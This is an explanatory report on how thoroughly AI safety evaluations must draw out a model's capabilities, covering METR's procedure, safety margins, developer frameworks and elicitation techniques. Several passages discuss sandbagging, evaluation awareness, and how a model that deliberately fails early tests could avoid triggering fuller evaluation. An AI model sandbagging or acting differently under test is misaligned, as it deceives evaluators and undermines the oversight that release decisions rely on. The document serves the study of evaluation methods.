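# How Complete Must Capability Elicitation Be in Safety Evaluations of AI Models?

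## What capability elicitation is and what safety evaluations use it for

Capability elicitation means bringing an AI model's measured performance up to what the model can achieve. Evaluators do this by improving the prompts, providing software tools, allowing more computing time per question, or training the model further before they test it. It is part of safety evaluation, in which developers, government institutes and independent organisations try to find out whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network.

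Developers use these tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Large developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. If a new model scores below a threshold, the developer releases it with lighter safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 put the model at the company's CB-1 level, meaning that it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict on that newer model, partly because it had not improved on several weaknesses that had counted against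 CB-2 before. The verdict is sound only if the model really has those weaknesses, rather than showing them because of how the evaluators ran it.

OpenAI uses similar thresholds, called High and Critical. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside it, does not. Such findings can change who gets to use a model. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI was assessing the model's cybersecurity abilities against the Critical threshold. It announced that only a group of testers would have access to the most advanced of those abilities at first.

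A high score shows that a model has a capability, provided it didn't cheat or memorise the answers, but a low score doesn't show that it lacks one. The model may be unable to do the task, or it may have failed because the evaluators gave it a confusing prompt, no tools or too little time. If they mistake the second kind of failure for inability, the developer may release a model that is over the capability threshold with safeguards meant for one below it, and users who set the model up better may be the first to notice. For this reason, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a provider's capability evaluation as a lower bound, which an outsider with more computing power or better software can exceed, possibly by a wide margin. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation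 improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models, gave three reasons for measuring a model with some improvements added instead of as it is. First, someone may modify the model if its weights (the numbers that make it up) are published or stolen, or if an employee has access to them. Second, even when the weights are secure, the users of a popular product will try a great many prompts and tools. Third, an outside evaluator may suspect that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes such an adjustment harder to hide. In a companion report, METR (2024) explained its use of a safety margin, an allowance added to the measured score for abilities that later improvements could unlock.

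### The main terms

A capability is something a model can do under favourable conditions, even if it doesn't normally do it. A model that repairs a faulty program when it has a command line and several attempts has that capability, even if it fails when it gets only one answer in a chat window. A propensity is what a model tends to do in a given kind of situation, for example whether it repairs the program or deletes the test that exposes the fault.

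Evaluators need evidence of both capabilities and propensities. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), dangerous capabilities indicate which hazards a system poses, and propensities indicate how likely it is to cause harm. Evidence of one can't replace evidence of the other, since showing that a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes. The distinction is not sharp, though. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), an essay for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Joshua Clymer writes that he does not know how to separate skills from propensities precisely, so he uses a working definition.

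Elicitation is any procedure meant to raise a model's measured performance to what the model can achieve. A simple example is giving the model a command line so that it can run the program it is repairing. UK AISI's techniques also include generating several answers and keeping the best, having copies of a model criticise one another, and placing the model in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Some evaluators aim for less than the maximum. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, defines elicitation as raising performance to a level relevant to the question at hand. For example, an evaluator who wants to know how well a model will serve ordinary customers doesn't need a score that only a specialist could reproduce.

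A latent capability is an ability the model has but does not show in ordinary use or testing. For example, a model may never open a debugger (a tool for tracing faults) on its own but use one well once the prompt mentions it. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach. If a model makes 30 successful repairs in 100 with a plain prompt and would make 65 with the best set-up, the gap is 35 points. An evaluator who has only the measured score can't tell whether there is a gap or how large it is. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim without its elicitation conditions as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

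Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance that hides a capability. A model would be sandbagging if it found the fault, reasoned that a good score would bring restrictions, and submitted a repair it knew wouldn't work. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term more loosely as performing below capability on evaluations, "potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions". If the underperformance didn't have to be deliberate, the term would also cover a model that failed because its command line had crashed.

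Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model shows it by remarking in its written reasoning that the faulty program looks like a planted exercise. Such a model may still do its best, so awareness is not itself sandbagging, but it lets a model behave differently under test. NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks proves little. OpenAI saw more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the findings that Mowshowitz quotes.

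### The four steps of a capability evaluation

In Clymer's working definition, a capability evaluation produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will achieve on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. An evaluation must provide this bound before it can support a release decision. The definition is compatible with the description of an evaluation as a lower bound in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, which covers what the developer has left when the assumptions behind the upper bound fail. Redwood Research divides the procedure into four steps, all of which can be illustrated with a harmless example, software repair.

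The evaluator first specifies a risk metric, which can be a yes-or-no question or a quantity, such as the number of backdoors (hidden entry points) a model inserts into a company's code each month. As a harmless example, suppose a company receives 400 bug reports a month and wants to know how many of the bugs a model could fix without human help. The company has set a threshold of 240 fixes a month, above which it will review the model's work more strictly.

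The evaluator then chooses a proxy task, which is close to the real activity and can be run and scored. Next month's faults don't exist yet, so the company collects 200 old ones, each with an automatic test that shows whether a repair works.

To elicit the model's capability, the company then gives the model a command line, rewrites instructions that it misread, allows more attempts, and checks what changes. These adjustments can inflate a score as well as correct it, because a prompt tuned on particular faults may help only with those faults. NAAIMES therefore recommends splitting the items into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, typically 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent that nobody looks at until the final run. Here the sets could contain 4, 150 and 46 faults.

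The last step is to extrapolate from the proxy to the metric, which assumes that new faults resemble old ones. That assumption needs a separate argument. Say the model repairs 30 of the 46 held-back faults, or 65 per cent. At that rate, it would repair about 261 of 400 reports a month. With only 46 faults, the 95 per cent margin of error is 14 percentage points either way, so a cautious evaluator would put the ceiling at 79 per cent, or 316 repairs. Both figures are above 240, so the stricter review goes ahead.

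If the test leaves out the command line, the same model repairs 14 of the 46 faults, or 30 per cent. Even the top of the margin of error, 44 per cent, corresponds to only 175 repairs a month, so the company concludes with apparent statistical confidence that the model is under the threshold. The margin of error accounts for chance in which faults were among the 46, but not for the missing tool. Testing more faults in the same way would therefore make the company more confident in a wrong conclusion.

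Clymer distinguishes two kinds of elicitation by where extra performance might come from. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a person could get out of the model by modifying it or building software around it, while generalization-bounding elicitation does the same for how much better the model itself might perform on inputs in deployment that the test lacked. In both, the evaluator replaces an unknown with a stand-in at least as dangerous. For human attackers, the stand-in is a red team, people who play the attacker, and the evaluator compares their labour and skill with those of the likely attackers. For example, 100 full-time contractors probably outmatch the likely pool of lone terrorists. Developers do not always make that comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider 50 per cent on this criterion because its framework listed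 suitable techniques without showing that they would match the efforts of likely attackers.

### Why a model may score below its ability

METR calls a model's failure "real" if it has no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, and "spurious" if a bug fix or a little extra training would correct it on nearly any task. METR had not tested this distinction experimentally and described its recommendations as reasoned guesses. It still helps in interpreting failed runs, because many causes of a low score have little to do with what the model can do.

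Poor prompts and tools are the most ordinary reasons a model scores below its ability. In one of METR's examples, the software around the model accidentally cuts off the end of the instructions. In another, the model submits its answer without checking it, with most of its computing allowance unused, and a reminder of how much remains would fix this. Models also make false assumptions, such as that they can't use the internet when they can, or that a human will finish the job.

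Refusals are another cause. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses to write an attack program scores zero on that task. METR classes ethical refusals as spurious because a small amount of further training is likely to remove them, and anyone who holds the weights could do that training. Evaluators often avoid the problem by testing a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. Anthropic used a helpful-only variant of Claude Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, to measure how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign.

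A model may also do badly because it works the way a person would. Language models learn from human writing, and human methods do not always suit them. METR's examples include attempting mental arithmetic when the model could run a line of code, and writing a long program without testing the pieces. Clymer points to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants. An agent limited to the human rate would have lost any benefit of checking its score more often. This cause is harder to remove than a refusal, because a correction that helps on one kind of task may hurt on another, and human evaluators may not think of the better method.

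Sometimes the test is at fault because the automatic scorer marks a correct answer wrong, a file is missing, or the task depends on a website that blocks automated visitors. The copy of the model being tested may also be defective. NAAIMES notes that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example after compressing its weights to save memory. It advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large discrepancies.

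Developers also limit what users can do with a model by adding safeguards outside it. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, are the same model. Anthropic offers Fable to the public with safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos to vetted users with looser safeguards. A biology test run on Fable would measure the model and its safeguards together, so the result would be useful for assessing the public product but misleading about what someone could do with stolen weights. Anthropic based its threshold judgements on Mythos.

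Sandbagging is the only one of these causes in which the model deceives the evaluator. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an outline for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities, distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary under-elicitation and called it hypothetical at the time. The two need different remedies because a better tool only helps a model that is trying. Both can produce the same score, so researchers have had to design experiments to tell them apart. A doubtful score doesn't show that the model is hiding anything, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats gaps in evaluation as a source of uncertainty rather than proof of a dangerous hidden capability.

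### Two research aims

Researchers can respond to this uncertainty in two ways. The first is to try to draw out everything a model can do. UK AISI says its own evaluations should reveal everything that people could accomplish with a model. If evaluators could do that, the reason for a low first score would matter much less, because the same effort would overcome refusals, bad tools and sandbagging.

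The other aim is to examine deceptive behaviour, in which a model misleads its developers or users, including by sandbagging, lying or acting covertly. The evaluator asks whether the model reports its work truthfully and whether it performs worse when success would have unwelcome consequences. These are questions about propensity, and a researcher can study them without knowing the highest score the model could reach.

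In practice the aims overlap. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) concerns models that might covertly pursue their own goals. It requires evaluators either to elicit performance close to the ceiling of the model's ability or to know how to extrapolate to it. It also requires a reason to believe that the model is not sandbagging, and proposes three: the model is incapable of it, reliable monitoring would have caught the intention, or the evaluators took measures that prevent it. Developers already report both kinds of test together. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) contains assessments of biological, cyber and self-improvement capabilities along with a test named Blocker Deception. However, evaluators have limited time with each model before release, and they disagree about which aim to prioritize.

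## How much elicitation counts as enough

No evaluator can try every prompt, tool and training method on a model, so elicitation is never complete. A release decision requires only that the test bring out at least as much capability as the model's likely misusers, or the deployment itself, would. How much that is depends on the threat. A hobbyist with a chat window and a government laboratory with a stolen copy of the weights will get very different performance from the same model, so an evaluation thorough enough to cover the hobbyist can be far too weak to cover the laboratory.

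### Bounding people and bounding the model

Clymer's essay for Redwood Research sets different standards for its two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation is enough when the red team is as good at elicitation as the likely attackers. Clymer grants that the worldwide community of people who tinker with open models will always outdo a red team. But the red team can still keep up with a lone terrorist, because the community publishes its methods and both can read them. The argument is weaker for an adversary that keeps its methods secret, such as an intelligence service. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) counted only techniques available to a "moderately resourced group", without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure.

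Generalization-bounding elicitation has no human opponent to measure against, so the standard is a version of the model that behaves as badly in the test as the real one might in use, where a much longer task or a sign that testing is over could trigger dangerous behaviour that nobody asked for. To argue that elicitation has produced such a version, the evaluator lists the reasons the model might underperform and shows that each was either removed by elicitation or unlikely to begin with. Clymer's list includes sandbagging, an aversion to harmful tasks that survives helpful-only training, and a tendency to imitate what a human would do.

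Whether helpful-only training removes a behaviour depends largely on how widely the behaviour appears. An aversion to harm appears on many tasks, so the training will probably remove it if the developer includes some dangerous tasks. If a model sandbags only on the few tests that decide its release, the training can't correct the sandbagging because it never appears there. Extra effort therefore affects the two bounds differently. Ten more engineers make a red team a better stand-in for terrorists, but if all ten train the model on tasks where it is already trying, they learn nothing about the tasks where it sandbags.

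### Secure servers and released weights

Both standards are easiest to apply to a deployment that doesn't change. Real deployments change as people find better ways to use a model, and Clymer doubts that a developer could assemble a group that could stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. The developer can instead monitor improvements as they arrive or forecast them.

Monitoring works as long as the weights stay on secure servers. The developer tests the model under a cautious approximation of current conditions, then repeats the test as scaffolds and training methods improve. Each evaluation needs to stay valid only until the next one, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model if the score nears the threshold.

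Once the weights are public, the developer can still run new tests, but it can do little about the results because nobody can recall the copies. It therefore has to forecast before release how capable future methods will make the model. Theft creates the same problem, except that the developer doesn't choose the date. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic left a safety margin in case someone stole a model in the months after testing, or modified it through the company's fine-tuning products, and so pushed it over a threshold. The company conceded that estimating these effects was "very difficult given the state of research today".

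### METR's procedure

METR's 2024 guidelines set out a procedure for deciding when to stop elicitation. The aim is a score that reflects what the model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, without the evaluator having to make all those improvements. The evaluator practises on a development set of tasks and keeps a separate test set for the end.

The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which means training the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, and putting it in the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason in writing, run commands and read the output, and keep track of a task too long to fit in its input. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator uses the best-performing one. If the result is noticeably worse at these basics than models of the previous generation, something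 is probably wrong with the set-up.

The evaluator then reads the failed runs on the development set and sorts the failures. Besides the spurious and real failures already described, METR has a category for trade-offs, where an easy fix for one task may cause trouble on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of computing allowance before it finishes. Telling it to check less would help on that task but hurt on tasks that need careful checking.

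An evaluator who calls too many failures spurious will inflate the score, and one who calls too few spurious will deflate it, so METR gives criteria for deciding when a bad habit is spurious. The criteria are that an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the habit, that GPT-4 could learn to identify it, and that it keeps recurring in the same direction. For example, always assuming tasks are easier than they are is a spurious failure, while sometimes overestimating and sometimes underestimating how much computing a method will need is a real one.

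The evaluator must fix every spurious failure and make a good-faith attempt to fix the real ones. Trade-offs can either be corrected as if they were spurious or addressed with a reasonable general fix found on the development set. The evaluator keeps reading, fixing and running again until no spurious failures remain and they have either addressed every major type of failure, or addressed the five most important causes and found that new types keep emerging. Stopping after five causes limits the work, but the sixth may not be small.

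The evaluator then moves to the test set and still corrects spurious failures, by fixing the problem and running the task again, by repairing it and letting the model continue from that point, or by counting the run as a success. The evaluator leaves real failures uncorrected, along with trade-offs they tried to fix earlier if the fix didn't carry over. Researchers may decide which runs to exclude or repeat, but not in a way that lowers the total. METR treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

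Some patterns in the results should also make the evaluator suspicious. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the fixes work only on the development tasks. Frequent failure on easy tasks points to poor elicitation. If repeated runs of one task score 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, the instructions may be ambiguous or a tool may be crashing.

Finally, the evaluators write a report explaining why each imperfect test run fell short, and an outsider can check these explanations against the transcripts. They also sign an attestation that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. METR wanted someone to check both statements later, by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the projected performance with what agents actually achieve.

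METR had not carried out a full evaluation by this method when it wrote the guidelines. On a companion page, *Resources*, it hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, and it expected errors in both directions. The score will be too low if an easily fixed limitation never shows up as a distinct failure, and too high if the evaluators excuse real failures as spurious. A team could follow every step and still be wrong about the model, but outsiders can see where it made its judgements, which is the procedure's main advantage.

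METR (2025) advises developers who have to satisfy European rules. Its example framework calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, appropriate safety margins, and a combination of lighter and full evaluations at specified points in a model's development. The state of the art advances, so a developer that repeats the same procedure every year will eventually fall short of it.

### How large a margin

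Suppose a developer's capability threshold is 60 per cent on a set of cybersecurity tasks. After their best effort, its evaluators get 45 per cent from a new model, and they expect better prompts and scaffolds to raise that score by two points a month.

If the model stays on the company's servers, the evaluators will test it again in five months, so they add a margin of 10 points to its score. That makes 55 per cent, which is below the threshold, and the company releases the model with its lighter safeguards. If the company wants to publish the weights, other people will go on improving the model long after those five months, so the evaluators add 20 points to the same score. That makes 65 per cent, which is over the threshold. Any margin above 15 points puts the model over the threshold, and at two points a month it would improve by 15 points in seven and a half months. Even the 20-point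 margin covers only ten months of improvement, while the weights will stay in circulation indefinitely.

Sampling error adds to this, as in the software-repair example. With 100 tasks it is about 10 points either way, and a cautious evaluator who adds it to the 10-point safety margin gets 65 per cent even for the model on secure servers. With 1,000 tasks it falls to about 3 points, and the total is 58 per cent.

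The assumption of two points a month could be based on how much earlier improvements in prompts and tools raised scores. METR measured such gains and offered the results as a basis for "very approximate estimates". It thought they might be too high, because the tasks may have been of just the right difficulty for the best GPT-4 agents to benefit. But it also thought a team with access to the weights could probably achieve significantly more. An average gain is a poor guide to a margin, because the margin has to cover unusually large gains too.

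A track record would be better evidence. Suppose a developer records the first elicited score for each of 20 models and the best score anyone gets from that model within a year. If the later score is more than 10 points higher for two of them, a 10-point margin has failed one time in ten, and the developer can decide whether that is acceptable. The later checks that METR proposed would produce such a record. It would work best for models on secure servers, where the margin has to hold only until the next test. For published weights, the record would need to cover as many years as people are likely to use them, and it would still be weak evidence about new kinds of elicitation methods.

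The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, specified using 1 per cent of computing for elicitation and a sixfold buffer, meaning that a model should still be below the threshold after a large further increase in scale. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 the company replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the efforts of likely attackers and an informal estimate of future gains. Anthropic said this was because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer confidently.

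The company also had trouble following its own rule. In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best or prompting the model to reason in writing. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low, which may well have been right, but the fixed numbers had not ensured even basic elicitation.

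### What companies and the EU require

By December 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments on elicitation in seven of them. Several describe how much elicitation is enough by reference to an attacker. Microsoft, for example, commits to extrapolating from the resources its evaluators used to those available to the people in its threat models. None of the seven elicitation passages METR quotes specifies a number of hours or attempts, or a margin in points.

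OpenAI's commitment is among the most specific. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, as METR quotes it, the company tests a model at its most capable settings, with the best available scaffolds, in a version that almost never refuses. It matches the elicitation to the access attackers will have, so it fine-tunes the model if it plans to release the weights. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

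OpenAI was still using this framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. This standard is more cautious than waiting until a model has shown such capabilities, because it allows for abilities that the evaluators failed to elicit. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

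Google DeepMind commits to less. According to METR, the company writes in version 3.0 of its framework, from 2025, that it seeks to give the model "appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" so that the evaluation is more likely to cover the systems people will build with it. The company decides what is appropriate and how close to those systems the evaluators must get.

Anthropic's commitment has changed the most. Its 2025 policy required it to show that researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. It had to test versions without safety training and consider what scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting might add. If it could not show that the model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. Weak elicitation was therefore supposed to count against release.

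Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, effective from July 8, has no separate criterion for elicitation. The company instead promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, for instance through capability evaluations, and publishes its reasoning in regular risk reports. It says it can't specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In some circumstances outside reviewers must judge the rigour of the analysis, and Anthropic wants them to know how evaluations can mislead. A good reviewer might catch poor elicitation that a checklist would miss, but the policy no longer sets a minimum that the company must meet. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, with a tiered system for evaluating capabilities.

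The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, has the most demanding wording. Companies sign it voluntarily, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that those who follow it comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.2, which METR reproduces, requires evaluations with "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation. The techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. The code thus covers both of Clymer's concerns, what people could get out of a model and whether the model holds back. It allows a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models.

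A standard based on the state of the art compares evaluators with one another, so if the whole field is bad at drawing out some ability, a developer can use the best known methods and still miss it. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires elicitation to match the capabilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. This requirement is closer to Clymer's standard for a red team and harder to satisfy by copying a competitor.

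Companies differ widely in how well they justify their elicitation efforts. In December 2025, SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve published frameworks on whether they show that the company's elicitation would be comprehensive enough. OpenAI received 90 per cent, Anthropic and Microsoft 75 per cent each, and five companies zero. Scores were lower for explaining how the assessment accounts for later improvements, such as better scaffolds or fine-tuning. Anthropic and Microsoft led with 50 per cent, while seven of the twelve companies received 10 per cent or less. An outsider would need this explanation to judge a safety margin. Anthropic's scores predate the 2026 rewrite of its framework, so they reflect commitments it has since replaced.

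SaferAI scored what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. The Future of Life Institute examined what eight companies had reported about particular models by November 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described using tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts. They reported up to five attempts on a virology test for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 12 on hacking challenges for GPT-5, and between 10 and 50 in cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI named several other techniques without specifying which evaluations had used them. Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba reported no elicitation methods for their models, although Meta is one of the seven companies whose frameworks contain a commitment on elicitation. These five companies may have used methods they did not report, but readers cannot estimate the elicitation gap behind a low score from any of them.

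### Testing in stages

Full elicitation takes a lot of work, which may be wasted on a model far below the threshold. If a model fails nearly every task, a month of work on its scaffold will mostly confirm that it is weak. A developer can reasonably use quicker tests early on, provided that full elicitation is ready before a model could reach the threshold. If it isn't ready by then, the developer has to pause until it is.

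Developers can make a test less work to run by using easier tasks or weaker elicitation, but these have opposite effects on when the test triggers a warning. If every part of the easier test is also part of the real one, a model will pass the easier test first, so the warning comes early. Weaker elicitation lowers the model's score, so the warning comes late unless the developer lowers the score that triggers it.

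Suppose again that the threshold is 60 per cent, and that full elicitation has never added more than 35 points to a model's plain-prompt score. A model that scores below 25 per cent with a plain prompt should then score below 60 with full elicitation. If the plain-prompt score could rise by 10 points before the next plain-prompt test, the developer should begin full elicitation when it reaches 15 per cent. The 35-point figure needs the same kind of evidence as a safety margin, and it could suddenly become too low if a new training method makes models much better at using tools. Leaving out powerful techniques that take little effort, such as written reasoning and basic tools, is therefore risky even at an early stage. Sandbagging is a further problem, because a model that deliberately fails the plain-prompt test will never trigger full elicitation.

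Several developers evaluate models in stages. OpenAI combines "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources, with less frequent and more rigorous "Deep Dives", according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Microsoft runs a preliminary assessment at least every six months and examines a model more deeply if it shows frontier capabilities, according to METR. G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have definitively placed below that threshold. This saves a great deal of work, but the result depends on the other company's elicitation and on whether G42 has elicited enough of its own model's ability to make the comparison fair.

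Frequent testing can also make testing less thorough. Anthropic originally required a comprehensive evaluation every three months. According to its change log, it found that its teams were rushing to meet the schedule instead of improving their methods, and in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. One round finished three days late because the teams were still refining their elicitation, and Anthropic thought the extra time improved the results. A longer interval gives evaluators time to find more of what a model can do, but the margin then has to cover six months of outside progress instead of three.

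The EU code also lets companies evaluate models in stages. At trigger points during development, such as a given amount of training computation, companies may run lighter evaluations that do not meet the standard in Appendix 3. According to the text reproduced by METR, they must complete a full assessment before they place the model on the market. A developer that keeps its model on secure servers can repeat that assessment later and correct an error, but one that publishes the weights does not have that opportunity, so it has to complete full elicitation before release.

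## Prompts, tools and computing budget

Many elicitation methods leave the model's weights unchanged, so ordinary users can apply them too. Each one repairs a different kind of failure.

### Prompts, reasoning and tools

Clearer instructions help when a model can do a task but misinterprets the request. A model asked to repair a program, for example, may describe the repair instead of making it. A few worked examples in the prompt can also help when a format is easier to show than to explain. Evaluators can revise prompts by hand or, as NAAIMES suggests, have a language model revise them.

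A new prompt can fix only some failures. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* examined 6,390 runs in which agents built on nine models attempted 71 hacking exercises. One agent refused in 10 per cent of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30 per cent. Several often gave up on difficult tasks, and two called a tool on fewer than half of their turns, although the instructions required a call on every turn. Better instructions might stop agents from giving up or skipping tool calls. The refusals call for a helpful-only model, and only the provider can switch off its filter.

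Step-by-step reasoning helps with problems that are too long for the model to solve in one go. Each step it writes down becomes input for the next, much as a person doing long multiplication writes down the partial products. Many recent models reason this way by default and have a setting for how much effort to spend. More effort usually raises the score, but there are limits. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call, because accuracy on one of their tests reportedly peaks there. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

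Tools help with tasks that a model can work out how to do but can't do reliably by writing text, such as exact arithmetic or looking up a recent fact. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights. With a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, it outperformed the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Toolformer needed some extra training to use its tools, but evaluators can usually connect tools to a current model without further training.

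### Repeated attempts

Running a model again helps when it can solve a task but makes a mistake on most runs. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt. The chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 65 per cent. With 44 attempts, that chance rises to 99 per cent.

Those successes are useful only to someone who can recognise them. A hacker can see whether a stolen password works, but a student who has to pick at random from ten different answers to a mathematics problem, one of them correct, has only a 10 per cent chance of being right.

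*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured both situations. The researchers gave a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems, and it produced at least one correct answer to 98.44 per cent of them. But when they had to choose a final answer by majority vote or with a second model that scored the candidates, they got no more than 41.41 per cent right. Software repair went better because automatic tests could identify the working repairs. Another model fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each and 56 per cent with 250.

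The software result also shows why evaluators can't put an average success rate into the formula. If every attempt at every fault had a 15.9 per cent chance of success, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, but the success rate varied widely between faults. Similarly, a model that averages 10 per cent over 100 tasks might always solve ten of them and never solve the other 90, in which case ten attempts at each task would still solve only 10 per cent. If it instead solves half the tasks 20 per cent of the time and never solves the rest, ten attempts at each would solve about 45 per cent.

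Attempts at a single task may not be independent either. They can all fail because of the same broken tool or the same false belief, and a low temperature (the setting that controls randomness) makes the answers more alike. Some set-ups deliberately make one attempt depend on another. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a test of hacking ability, agents that had failed once received a summary of their attempt and targeted feedback before starting over, which raised success rates by 5 to 7 percentage points.

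Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. To estimate it, Brown and colleagues ran each task N times, where N is at least k, and counted the successes, c. The estimate for one task is 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose a model succeeds in 2 of 20 attempts and k is 10. The chance that a random ten of those attempts would include neither success is 10/20 × 9/19, or 24 per cent, so the estimate of pass@10 is 76 per cent. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/N)^k, gives 65 per cent here, and its estimates are too low on average.

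A low success rate may not be much of an obstacle to an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked. METR (2026) describes a measure that divides the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. At $2 an attempt and a 10 per cent success rate, each success costs $20 on average.

### Scaffolds and several copies

A scaffold runs the model in a loop and returns the results of its commands, which helps with tasks that the model can't complete in a single answer. It can also replace the early part of a long run with a summary, so that the model doesn't lose track when the record becomes too long for its input.

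Scaffolds can also make a model perform worse. When METR tested a model in versions of two publicly available scaffolds, AutoGPT and ReAct, it did noticeably worse than in METR's own basic scaffold, which offered only two tools. A low score from one ready-made scaffold is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot do the task.

Several copies of a model can divide up a large job or criticise one another's work. This helps when the job is too big for one run, or when the model is better at finding mistakes than at avoiding them. It helps little if every copy lacks the same knowledge. Davidson and colleagues estimated that one such system improved performance on a programming test as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, but it cost about 80 times as much to run. A fair test of teamwork would compare the group with a single copy given the same budget.

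McFadyen and colleagues made a similar comparison using copies that did not communicate. They divided a fixed number of tokens among ten short attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many subjects, the average score was 61 per cent with ten short attempts and 42 per cent with one long attempt. On FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, the gain was only 3 points, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts. The study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, so the results for individual models are uncertain.

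### Two early estimates of the gains

In March 2024, METR published a measurement of the combined effect of such improvements. It ran agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, server repair and questions that required web searches. Each agent had a budget of 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

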